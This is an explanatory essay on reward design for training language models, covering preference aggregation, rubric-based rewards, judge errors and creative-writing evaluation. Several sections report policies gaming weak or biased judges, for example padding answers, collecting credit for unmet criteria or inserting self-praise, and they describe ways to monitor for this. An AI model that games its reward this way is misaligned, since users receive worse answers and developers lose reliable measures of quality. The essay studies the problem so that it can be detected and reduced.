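Six of the ten raters rank reply A first, and 60 percent prefer it to B and 60 percent prefer it to C. But B has the highest average win rate, because nearly everyone prefers it to C. The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these percentages are 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 54 percent of people prefer B to A, although only 40 percent do. As a result, training moves the policy toward B.

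If C, the least popular reply, had been left out of the comparisons, A would have won. A developer's choice to show raters a response or leave it out can therefore unintentionally change how the other responses rank.

There is a case for B, since no rater ranks it last, while four rank A last. But rankings leave out how much each reply matters to people. In the original example, A is worth 10 points to the six raters who like it and nothing to the other four, an average of 6, while B averages only 2.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons would make the chatbot mention the grant less often, which would be slightly more convenient for most users but would seriously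 hurt those who need the money.

Collecting more comparisons can't fix this. Suppose reply B is worth 3 points more than reply A to half of the raters and 1 point less to the other half. B is better on average, but the raters split evenly. They would also split evenly if B were worth 1 point more to the first half and 3 points less to the second, which would make B worse on average. The learned ranking does match average value when the hidden differences have the same distribution for every reply and are independent between replies, as with random noise.

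Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the six who favor A pretended to like C better than B, B's average would fall to 35 percent and A would win with 60. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. Real reward models generalize from limited data, so they follow Borda count only approximately.

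Siththaranjan and colleagues found signs of the problem in the HH-RLHF dataset, where some labels record which reply is more helpful and others record which is less harmful. They tested reward models on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4 percent of pairs, one trained on the harmlessness labels did so in 3.7 percent, and one trained on both did so in 25.1 percent.

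Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each response. A wide range indicates that the labels conflict, and a cautious developer can train on a score near the bottom of it. In one version, using the low score reduced the preference for harmful replies from 32.1 to 13.4 percent. Accuracy on the helpfulness labels stayed at 66.2 percent, two points below that of the standard reward model. This caution makes sense for safety, but if applied to every request, it would penalize any reply that a minority strongly dislikes.

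### Matching a single reference answer

Some datasets store one reference answer even for open requests. Suppose a user asks for a nineteenth-century English novel, the reference is *Middlemarch*, and the verifier rewards only that title. If two of eight rollouts name it and the other six name other good novels, the two get an advantage of +1.73 and the six get −0.58, so the update makes six good recommendations less likely. If this continues, the policy will recommend *Middlemarch* to everyone who asks. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that one good answer tends to displace the others even with a perfect verifier, but a single reference also determines which answer that is.

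With longer answers, the more common result is no learning. If a policy is equally likely to give any of 500 good replies, a group of eight will include the reference only 1.6 percent of the time. In all other groups, every reward and every advantage is zero.

A developer can avoid the zeros by scoring how closely a response resembles the reference, for example by counting shared words. This rewards imitating the reference, and GRPO exaggerates small differences. If seven rollouts share 20 percent of the reference's words and one shares 22 percent, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct answer among eight attempts at a hard problem. Listing several references works when there are few acceptable answers, as in a puzzle with two solutions, but nobody can list all the good replies to a request for advice.

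### Noise, information or a fixed standard

Developers usually treat disagreement as noise. They take the majority label or discard pairs on which raters disagree, as the public release of HelpSteer2 does. If a question has an answer and raters make independent mistakes, a majority vote is usually more reliable than one person. Plank accepts that a single label makes sense where people largely agree, as on whether a picture contains a bird. She objects to using one for questions such as whether a comment is toxic, where a majority vote hides a real difference of opinion. She also cites evidence that training only on high-agreement examples can make a model worse.

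The opposing view treats disagreement as information about the example. Plank traces this view in part to Aroyo and Welty (2015), who described a range of reasonable interpretations rather than one truth. In a 2019 study she cites, at least a fifth of the examples had more than one plausible label. She recommends publishing every rater's label and testing models against the whole distribution of answers. She acknowledges that errors are still hard to separate from meaningful variation, and that the evidence for training directly on individual labels is weaker in language than in computer vision. Even with a perfect record of how people disagree, the developer still has to decide whether the model should serve the majority, offer both versions or ask the user.

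A developer can also set the standard in advance by writing guidelines or appointing experts. For example, a company may reasonably decide that its assistant should prefer the shorter of two complete answers, and a rater who then picks the longer one has made an error under that rule. This gives training a consistent target, though it reflects the choices of whoever wrote the guidelines.

Experts disagree too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Some of this disagreement may be error, since reviewers are often overstretched or work outside their specialty, so the experiments don't show how much careful experts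 would disagree.

### The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks

Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in programming and mathematics, where software can check the result. If missing labels hold models back elsewhere, models should do worse on open-ended work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task and cites the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run.

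That study gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use per question. The agent, based on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors graded its work as conference submissions. They rejected both of the agent's papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A further run on one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same weaknesses.

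The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favored their own approach, and there were only two cases. Still, the low scores show that a task without a single correct answer can have clearly bad answers, so training might use clear differences in quality even where experts disagree about close cases.

Missing labels may not explain all of the failures. The agents broke strict page limits, which a program could check, and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They also got useful feedback on their open-ended work from AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and identified many of the problems that the human graders later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings rather than fixing the problems.

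METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by how long people need to do the tasks that models can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original data showed task length doubling every four months, and METR found in its update that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

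These results are evidence of a gap, but not that the gap is growing. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents at only one stage of development, and a low score on a test of judgment doesn't show whether models are catching up.

The scoring method accounts for some of the gap. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents score substantially lower when graders assess the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. A program can pass every test and still be too confusing to maintain, so an automatic score can overstate a model's ability even on tasks that seem fully checkable.

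## Rubrics and other substitutes for a correct answer

When a prompt has no correct answer, a developer can list what a good response should contain and reward the policy for each item its response includes. Other methods reward reasoning that makes a trusted answer more probable, or have the policy choose between finished responses instead of writing one. Each method gives GRPO a usable reward, but that reward measures something narrower than the quality of the response.

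### The weighted sum

A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, each with a weight. A judge reads the response and decides which criteria it meets. The reward is then

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of the positive weights)

A penalty is a criterion with a negative weight, so a response that does what the criterion describes gets a lower reward. Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn from a hot pan. The rubric gives 5 points for advising cool running water, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for suggesting a clean dressing, and subtracts 4 for suggesting ice. The table shows four responses and the advantages they would get as a GRPO group.

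| The response mentions | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, doctor and dressing | 10 | 1.0 | +1.64 |
| Water only | 5 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
| Doctor and dressing | 5 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
| Water, dressing and ice | 3 | 0.3 | −1.06 |

The second and third responses tie, although the third leaves out the treatment itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the weighted sum, because a response that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. A developer can prevent this by grouping criteria and awarding a group's points only to responses that meet every criterion in it.

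A single wrong verdict can also change the direction of an update. If the judge overlooks the ice, the fourth response gets a reward of 0.7 and an advantage of +0.12, so training makes the bad advice slightly more likely.

Some developers instead award points for avoiding a penalty, which adds its weight to both the score and the maximum. The response with ice then gets 7/14, or 0.5, and an empty response gets 4/14 instead of 0. This makes no difference in GRPO, because the normalization removes any shift or rescaling that a whole group shares. Raising negative totals to zero does matter, because responses with different negative totals then get the same reward.

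### Rubrics compared with a single score

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a rubric works better than asking a judge for an overall score. They had language models write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, using a reference answer as a guide. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, which the models labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

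One version used the weighted sum. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response a single score from 1 to 10. In the baselines, the judge used the same scale without a rubric and saw the response either alone or with the reference answer.

The version that gave a single score based on the rubric did best overall. Compared with scoring the response alone, it improved results by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 points would count as 31 percent. It did only slightly better than scoring with a reference answer. Rubrics written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct.

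Gunjal and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |
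| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Much of a good rubric's benefit may therefore come from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, which a developer may not have for an open-ended task.

The penalties made no measurable difference, as policies scored 37.2 percent with or without pitfall criteria. The researchers suggest that models cannot easily predict the mistakes a policy will make. Inconsistent wording may also have contributed. One of their sample pitfalls describes a fault (failing to mention the risks of overcorrection), while another describes what a good answer does (avoiding a false assumption), so a judge could easily confuse the two.

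HealthBench is also graded with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. A policy that had learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores too highly would therefore also have scored well on the test. GPQA-Diamond does not have this problem, and the gain on it was smaller.

### Judges that credit unmet criteria

Three of the same researchers later helped test for this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, using one of two judges to grade its responses against rubrics. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but only to monitor training. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical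 and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The training reward kept rising while the panel's reward leveled off. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with the weak judge on the medical prompts, showed about the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter policy.

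The share could rise partly because real improvements become rarer late in training, and chance changes in the judge's verdicts then make up more of the new credits. The HealthBench scores are better evidence that the policy got worse. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause, and found three common mistakes:

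- In 36 percent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. For example, it listed several items but did not explain at least three of them, as the criterion required.
- In 35 percent, the judge credited something the response had only implied or had left out, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- In 29 percent, the response was on the right topic but did not make the specific claim.

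The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Those proportions barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have benefited more and more from weaknesses present from the start.

The panel is too expensive for routine monitoring, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses became when the rubric was removed. If this gap shrinks, the policy is learning to write without the rubric what it would write with it. The gap tracked the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within runs, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward.

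This test also showed that training had captured little of the available improvement. The panel gave the starting model a reward of 0.75 when the model could see the medical rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Training with the weak judge never raised the reward without the rubric above 0.38. The model could already do most of what the rubrics required, but it could not predict those requirements from the question alone.

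### Biases planted in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one known bias at a time to a judge. The judge gave a bonus for certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format, and the researchers separately recorded the score without the bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following or medical prompts, in eight combinations of bias and dataset.

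The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations. The table shows the results on a benchmark from the same field as the training prompts, with a dash where the policy did not exploit the bias.

| Training | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
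| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for blessings | – | 43.2 |

Self-praise lowered scores the most on both benchmarks, leaving the policy well below its starting score. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin earlier when the rewarded feature was already more common in good responses, which is broadly consistent with conditional advantage.

The damage did not always lower scores on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares pairs of responses, the policy trained on instructions with a bonus for self-praise scored 10.5, while the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also favors some of the learned habits.

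### Rubrics that leave something out

A perfect judge would not help if the rubric omitted an important part of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for such omissions by asking the panel to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the model it had started from. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent. (Among prompts where both methods produced a majority verdict, the figure was 82 percent.)

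The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Training raised the rating for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered the ratings for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell by 1.02 points.

The researchers attribute this to the rubrics, which mostly reward including content. In the sample they examined, criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria for avoiding something, such as a false statement, made up 8.6 percent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose with it.

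Rubrics come out this way because of what a reference answer contains. A model writing a rubric can turn each fact in the reference into a criterion, but the reference does not list the false or irrelevant things that a response might add. In the burn example, the rubric has a penalty for recommending ice but none for recommending butter or toothpaste, or for adding three paragraphs about the history of burn treatment.

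The figure of 78.4 percent depends partly on the instructions the researchers gave the panel of judges. The panel had no rubric for the particular prompt, but the researchers told it to look closely at factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it counts heavily against the kind of response that the rubrics encouraged. Judges with other instructions might have preferred the starting model less often.

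The preference for the starting model was also weaker on HealthBench prompts. The panel without a rubric preferred it in 57 percent of the comparisons with a majority verdict, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but neither the training nor the ratings without a rubric used those rubrics. A more likely reason is that the policy's responses grew less on these prompts.

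A stronger judge reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. These figures differ slightly from the panel's because they come from a separate analysis. Each setup had only one training run, and no experiment changed the balance of the rubrics, so the link between that balance and the decline remains a correlation.

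Several methods try to repair the rubric or limit how far a policy can exploit it. *RubricArmor* (2026) searches for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step, so a policy that exploits a loophole in one criterion is rewarded less reliably, but this cannot add criteria missing from the rubric. Other methods revise the rubric as the policy changes.

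Rubrics can also fail to distinguish between good responses. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that overoptimization arises mainly at the top of the scale, where the reward cannot separate excellent responses from very good ones. In the burn example, once every rollout mentions water, a doctor and a dressing, they all earn 1.0, so training does not favor the clearest one.

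If part of the training data has checkable answers, a developer can use automatic checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which this combination worked better than either kind of reward alone.

### Agreement with a frontier judge

Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest choosing the judge that agrees best with stronger models. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on a wider range of judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* and found that it often fails. They screened 52 models as judges, selected 12, and used them to train Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial tasks. Three frontier models then graded the trained policies. The researchers also measured how well each training judge agreed with the frontier models on a fixed set of responses.

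The table shows results for seven of the judges on the hard HealthBench tasks. Agreement is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No training) | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
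| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The 8-billion-parameter policies trained with the two Gemma judges were equally good, although one judge agreed with the frontier models much more closely. In finance, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the frontier models on 90 percent of verdicts, and the policy trained with it scored 0.38. The smaller GPT-OSS model agreed with them on 86 percent, but the policy trained with it scored 0.45.

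Very weak judges did harm. LFM2 24B's verdicts on the hard tasks were little better than chance, and the smallest policy trained with it ended up writing responses about one token long. Judges with moderate agreement could also do harm. Training with Qwen3 8B as the judge left policies of all three sizes below their starting scores, and Plesner and colleagues could not find out why.

Agreement predicts so little partly because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. If a judge wrongly credits all of them with suggesting a dressing, every reward rises by the same amount and the advantages do not change. The same number of wrong verdicts would do more harm if they favored some responses over others or fell on criteria with large weights, but F1 counts all these errors equally.

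The experiment may also understate how useful agreement is. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement on only 20 or 40 tasks per field and did not repeat the training runs under controlled conditions, so chance could account for some of the differences in rank. In the legal and financial runs, responses grew longer until 35 to 96 percent of them hit the length limit, which could have affected the policies trained with some judges more than others.

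The study did not test for exploitation directly, so it does not contradict the finding that weak judges make exploitation more likely. The frontier models graded the final policies with rubrics, so padding that satisfied the criteria would have counted as improvement. Gemma 4 26B was on average one point out of 100 behind the best judge for each test, and grading 1,000 tasks with it cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the researchers chose Gemma after seeing the results and never trained a policy with a frontier judge for comparison.

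### Combining judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges in a group cancel out one another's mistakes, using the rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a single judge, the policy's HealthBench score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on the judge, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model.

Training with the average of two judges' scores gave a worse result than training with the better judge alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone gave 0.296, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave 0.338, and the average of their scores gave 0.307. Ignoring the roughly 5 percent of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the result for averaging to 0.347. Each ignored response is given the average reward of the others in its group, so its advantage is zero.

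The best result, 0.364, came from DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini with the same filter. The method also replaced each judge's single score with the probabilities that the judge gave to every score from 1 to 5, and gave more weight to a judge whose probabilities were concentrated on one score. Without the filter, this pair reached 0.330.

These gains are uncertain, partly because they depended heavily on how much disagreement the researchers tolerated. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the policy scored 0.314 with no filter, 0.330 when the filter removed 5 percent of responses and 0.273 when it removed 2 percent. There is no obvious reason why removing 2 percent would do so much harm, so results may vary a lot between training runs. The researchers also chose the threshold using prompts from the same benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, they tuned on separate questions and trained each policy five times.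 The policy trained with the best combination of judges scored 0.412 and the one trained with the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A filter that discards responses on which judges disagree also can't detect mistakes that the judges share. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same three kinds of mistake in a weak and a strong judge, and two judges won't disagree about a claim if both give credit for it when the response only implies it. If only one judge notices dangerous advice, the filter may discard the response, in which case training can't penalize it.

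One shared weakness was excess length, which a simple rule could reduce. In the same study, training with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge lengthened the average response from 1,610 to 3,869 characters. With a length penalty, responses averaged 1,815 characters and scored 0.314 on the subset of 1,000 prompts, compared with 0.296 without the penalty. The test cut off responses after about 4,000 characters, which may explain part of the gain.

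### The probability of a reference answer

If a developer has a good reference answer but no reliable way to compare the policy's answers with it, the reward can be based on the probability that the policy gives to the reference answer. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods from 2025, VeriFree and RLPR, that replace the verifier with this probability. The policy writes out its reasoning, and software then calculates how likely the policy would be to continue with the reference answer. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely earns a higher reward.

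When exactly one wording counts as correct, the VeriFree reward has the same average as exact matching. If the policy would write the reference answer 60 percent of the time after a certain line of reasoning, a verifier that accepted only that exact text would give a reward of 1 in 60 percent of samples and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.6. VeriFree gives 0.6 every time, so the reward doesn't depend on which answer is sampled. But if the reference is "1/2" and the policy would write "1/2" 60 percent of the time and "0.5" another 30 percent, its answer is right 90 percent of the time and the reward is still 0.6.

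For the updates to match as well, training must also make the reference answer more likely, because exact matching reinforces both a successful answer and the reasoning that led to it. The match holds for the raw rewards, but once GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the two methods can produce advantages of different sizes.

Long answers cause a separate difficulty because their probability is very low even when the policy predicts each token well. If the policy gives each of the 100 tokens in a reference a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole text is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.00003. A developer could average the token probabilities instead, but the average hardly depends on the tokens that decide whether the answer is right. If there is only one such token, raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the average by only 0.008, and differences in how predictable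 the other 99 tokens are could easily have a larger effect.

A wrong reference answer can do more damage when the reward depends on the probability the policy gives to that answer than when it depends on an exact match. With exact matching, a wrong reference has no effect unless a rollout gives the same wrong answer. But the policy gives every possible answer some probability. With GRPO's normalization, a rollout whose reasoning makes the wrong reference twice as likely as the other rollouts do gets a large advantage, even if the probability has only risen from one in a million to two in a million.

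Both methods also require the reference to be the only good answer, or close to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider them unsuitable for creative writing and questions of opinion. For example, if a policy is asked to name a nineteenth-century novel and the reference is *Middlemarch*, it gets almost no reward for reasoning that leads to *Bleak House*.

### Choosing between two responses

Zhang and colleagues propose changing the task so that it has a correct answer. They took about 20,000 examples from preference datasets, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The policy receives both responses in random order, reasons about them and answers A or B. A rule then checks whether the answer matches the chosen response.

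This removes errors in comparing answers, since a program can compare two letters perfectly, but it does not correct errors in the labels. If the rater picked the worse response, or the two were equally good, the policy still has to match the rater's choice to earn the reward. The policy can also earn the reward half the time by guessing, however poor its reasoning.

When the researchers trained a policy only on such questions, its responses stayed much shorter than those from ordinary training with a reward model. They considered this a serious restriction, so they added a second reward with a weight of 0.1. For this reward, the policy also wrote full responses to a set of prompts 5 percent the size of the original, and a reward model scored them.

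With both rewards, the method beat training with the reward model alone by an average of 2.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter policy and 3.29 points for a 14-billion-parameter one, across seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and instruction following. The averages combine benchmarks scored on different scales. The largest model in the comparison, for example, scored 7.65 on one and 75.23 on another, so the second has far more influence on the average. The gains don't show how well the multiple-choice questions would work on their own, because the final method still relied on a reward model to keep the policy writing full responses.

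### Filling gaps in existing text

*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) makes multiple-choice questions from text that has no answer key, such as textbook explanations, proofs from a mathematics forum and programs without tests. GPT-5 removes several important steps from a passage and writes plausible but wrong alternatives. The policy has to pick the original steps, and a program checks its choice.

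The researchers considered having the policy write the missing steps and a judge compare them with the original. But models that had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning tended to solve the whole problem from the beginning instead of filling the gap. Multiple-choice questions avoided this and did not require a judge during training.

The method produced more than 700,000 questions. Lu and colleagues added them to the training data of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had stopped improving after about 300 steps. The model's average score on 15 benchmarks rose by 2.27 points, whereas continuing with the old data lowered it by 0.79. Lu and colleagues also made 180,000 questions from web pages about computer security, a field with no public RLVR data. Training on these for 100 steps raised the average score on three security benchmarks by 4.44 points.

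About 70 percent of the new questions were still useful for a heavily trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 25 percent of its original training data. The researchers counted a question as useful if the model got it right in some rollouts and wrong in others. Guessing inflates this measure, because a model that chose at random among nine options would get at least one of 16 rollouts right on 85 percent of questions. GRPO would then reinforce the reasoning that preceded the lucky guess.

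Options other than the original text may also be correct. In one of the paper's sample questions, the missing line of code reserves memory for an array of five integers. One of the options marked wrong reserves memory for five memory addresses instead. These take up at least as much space on ordinary computers, so the program would still work, but a policy that chose this option would get no reward.

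Choosing an answer seems to teach skills that carry over to writing one, at least where answers can be checked. The benchmarks that improved included mathematics and code generation, in which the model had to write its own solution. The method's benefit for essays and letters is less clear. A policy can pick the better of two responses by spotting a flaw in the other, without being able to write either. The reward also never depends on prose the policy writes for a reader, so it can't teach the policy how long a reply should be or how to organize it.

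## Creative writing

Trained writers agree fairly often about which of two short passages is better, while general readers hardly agree at all. Such disagreement limits how accurately any reward can predict a single reader's choice. The two groups can also have opposite preferences, so a developer who trains on human preferences has to decide whose to use.

### How far readers agree

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares passages by trained writers with passages by AI models. Each pair had one of each, both in the style of the same well-known author. The readers were 28 writers from leading US creative writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers, and they did not know which passage was which. Agreement on writing quality (Cohen's kappa) was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general ones.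 If chance agreement is 50 percent, two trained readers made the same choice about 70 percent of the time and two general readers about 54 percent.

When readers disagree about which passage is better, no judge can match all of them. If each group of readers split in the same proportion on every pair, a judge that always picked the group's more popular passage would match a trained reader's choice 82 percent of the time and a general reader's 64 percent.

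When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers chose the AI passage about 27 percent of the time and the general readers about 57 percent, according to the paper's odds ratios. Training on the general readers' choices would therefore have rewarded prose that the trained readers disliked. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each author's complete works, the trained readers chose the AI passage 58 percent of the time and the general readers 70 percent. The passages were at most 450 words long, so the result is weak evidence about plot or structure in a novel.

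*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) suggests one source of the difference. A language model's scores for the novelty of expressions aligned with both experts' and crowd workers' preferences, but its scores for whether the expressions made sense in context aligned only with the crowd workers' preferences. The two groups may therefore disagree about which unusual expressions work.

A reader's judgment of a text can also depend on its origin. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports interviews with 21 writers who had preferred an AI text in a blind comparison and then learned that an AI wrote it. Some questioned their criteria for good writing, and others began to value process and intention over the quality of the prose. A reward based only on the text can't reflect this change.

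### How well judges predict readers' choices

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested judges on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, after removing responses with serious grammatical or factual errors. The table compares its results with those of *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which both trained their own judges. It gives the percentage of pairs on which each kind of judge matched the human choice.

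| Test pairs | Reward model with a single score | General-purpose judge | Judge trained to reason before scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, eight genres | 52.7 (average of 4) | 53.9 (average of 14) | about 65 (average of 3) |
| Chinese creative writing | 64.7 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Stories compared by screenwriters | 54.1 | 62.0 (best of 2) | 68.3 |

High accuracy on other tasks doesn't carry over to fiction. One public reward model ranked 94.3 percent of pairs correctly on RewardBench but only 56.4 percent of the Chinese creative writing pairs. *Beyond Correctness* emphasizes that one judge trained to reason reached 81.8 percent on the English pairs, but the same judge reached 73.3 percent on the Chinese pairs, and the other two such judges scored between 50.3 and 62.6 percent.

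The low scores in the first row may be partly due to doubtful labels. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. If none of the three calls a tie, at least two will always agree, so it is unclear how well even a perfect judge would do. Two of the four single-score reward models also have nearly identical English results in every genre, which may be a copying error.

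### A reward learned from published writing

Some judges consistently prefer a model's prose to an expert's. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) removed one section from each of several computer science papers and had GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 write a replacement of similar length. When the same two models compared the originals with the replacements, they preferred the replacement in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With rubrics generated by GPT-5.6, the replacement scored higher every time. Such rubrics mostly listed the paper's claims and results, so a section that restated the whole paper scored higher than one that left things out on purpose.

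The finding concerns academic prose and relies on the assumption that the published sections are better than their replacements, but no readers compared the two. For fiction, the trained readers' choices in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues support this assumption, but the general readers' choices do not.

Li and colleagues used the same assumption to learn a different reward:

1. They paired published passages with a model's attempts at the same passages.
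2. A language model followed a set of instructions to write a rubric for each prompt, and a judge scored both texts with it.
3. Another model examined the cases in which the published text lost and revised the instructions to increase its lead, "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".
4. They trained a policy on the resulting rubric scores, and could then repeat the process to find its remaining weaknesses.

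On papers held out from step 3, the published text initially trailed by 4.2 points and eventually led by 2.76. Its lead over GPT-5.6 was larger for well-written papers (1.39 points) than for poorly written ones (0.37), which suggests that the rubrics measure more than whether a human or a machine wrote the text.

The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue stories from public-domain books. On a scale where the original author's text scores 10, training raised the model's score from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best frontier model scored 6.8. GPT-5.6 graded the continuations instead of the judge used in training, but it used the same learned rubrics. In a blind test, the researchers themselves preferred the trained model's continuation to the starting model's in 19 of 20 cases. They did not compare it with the original author's text in that test.

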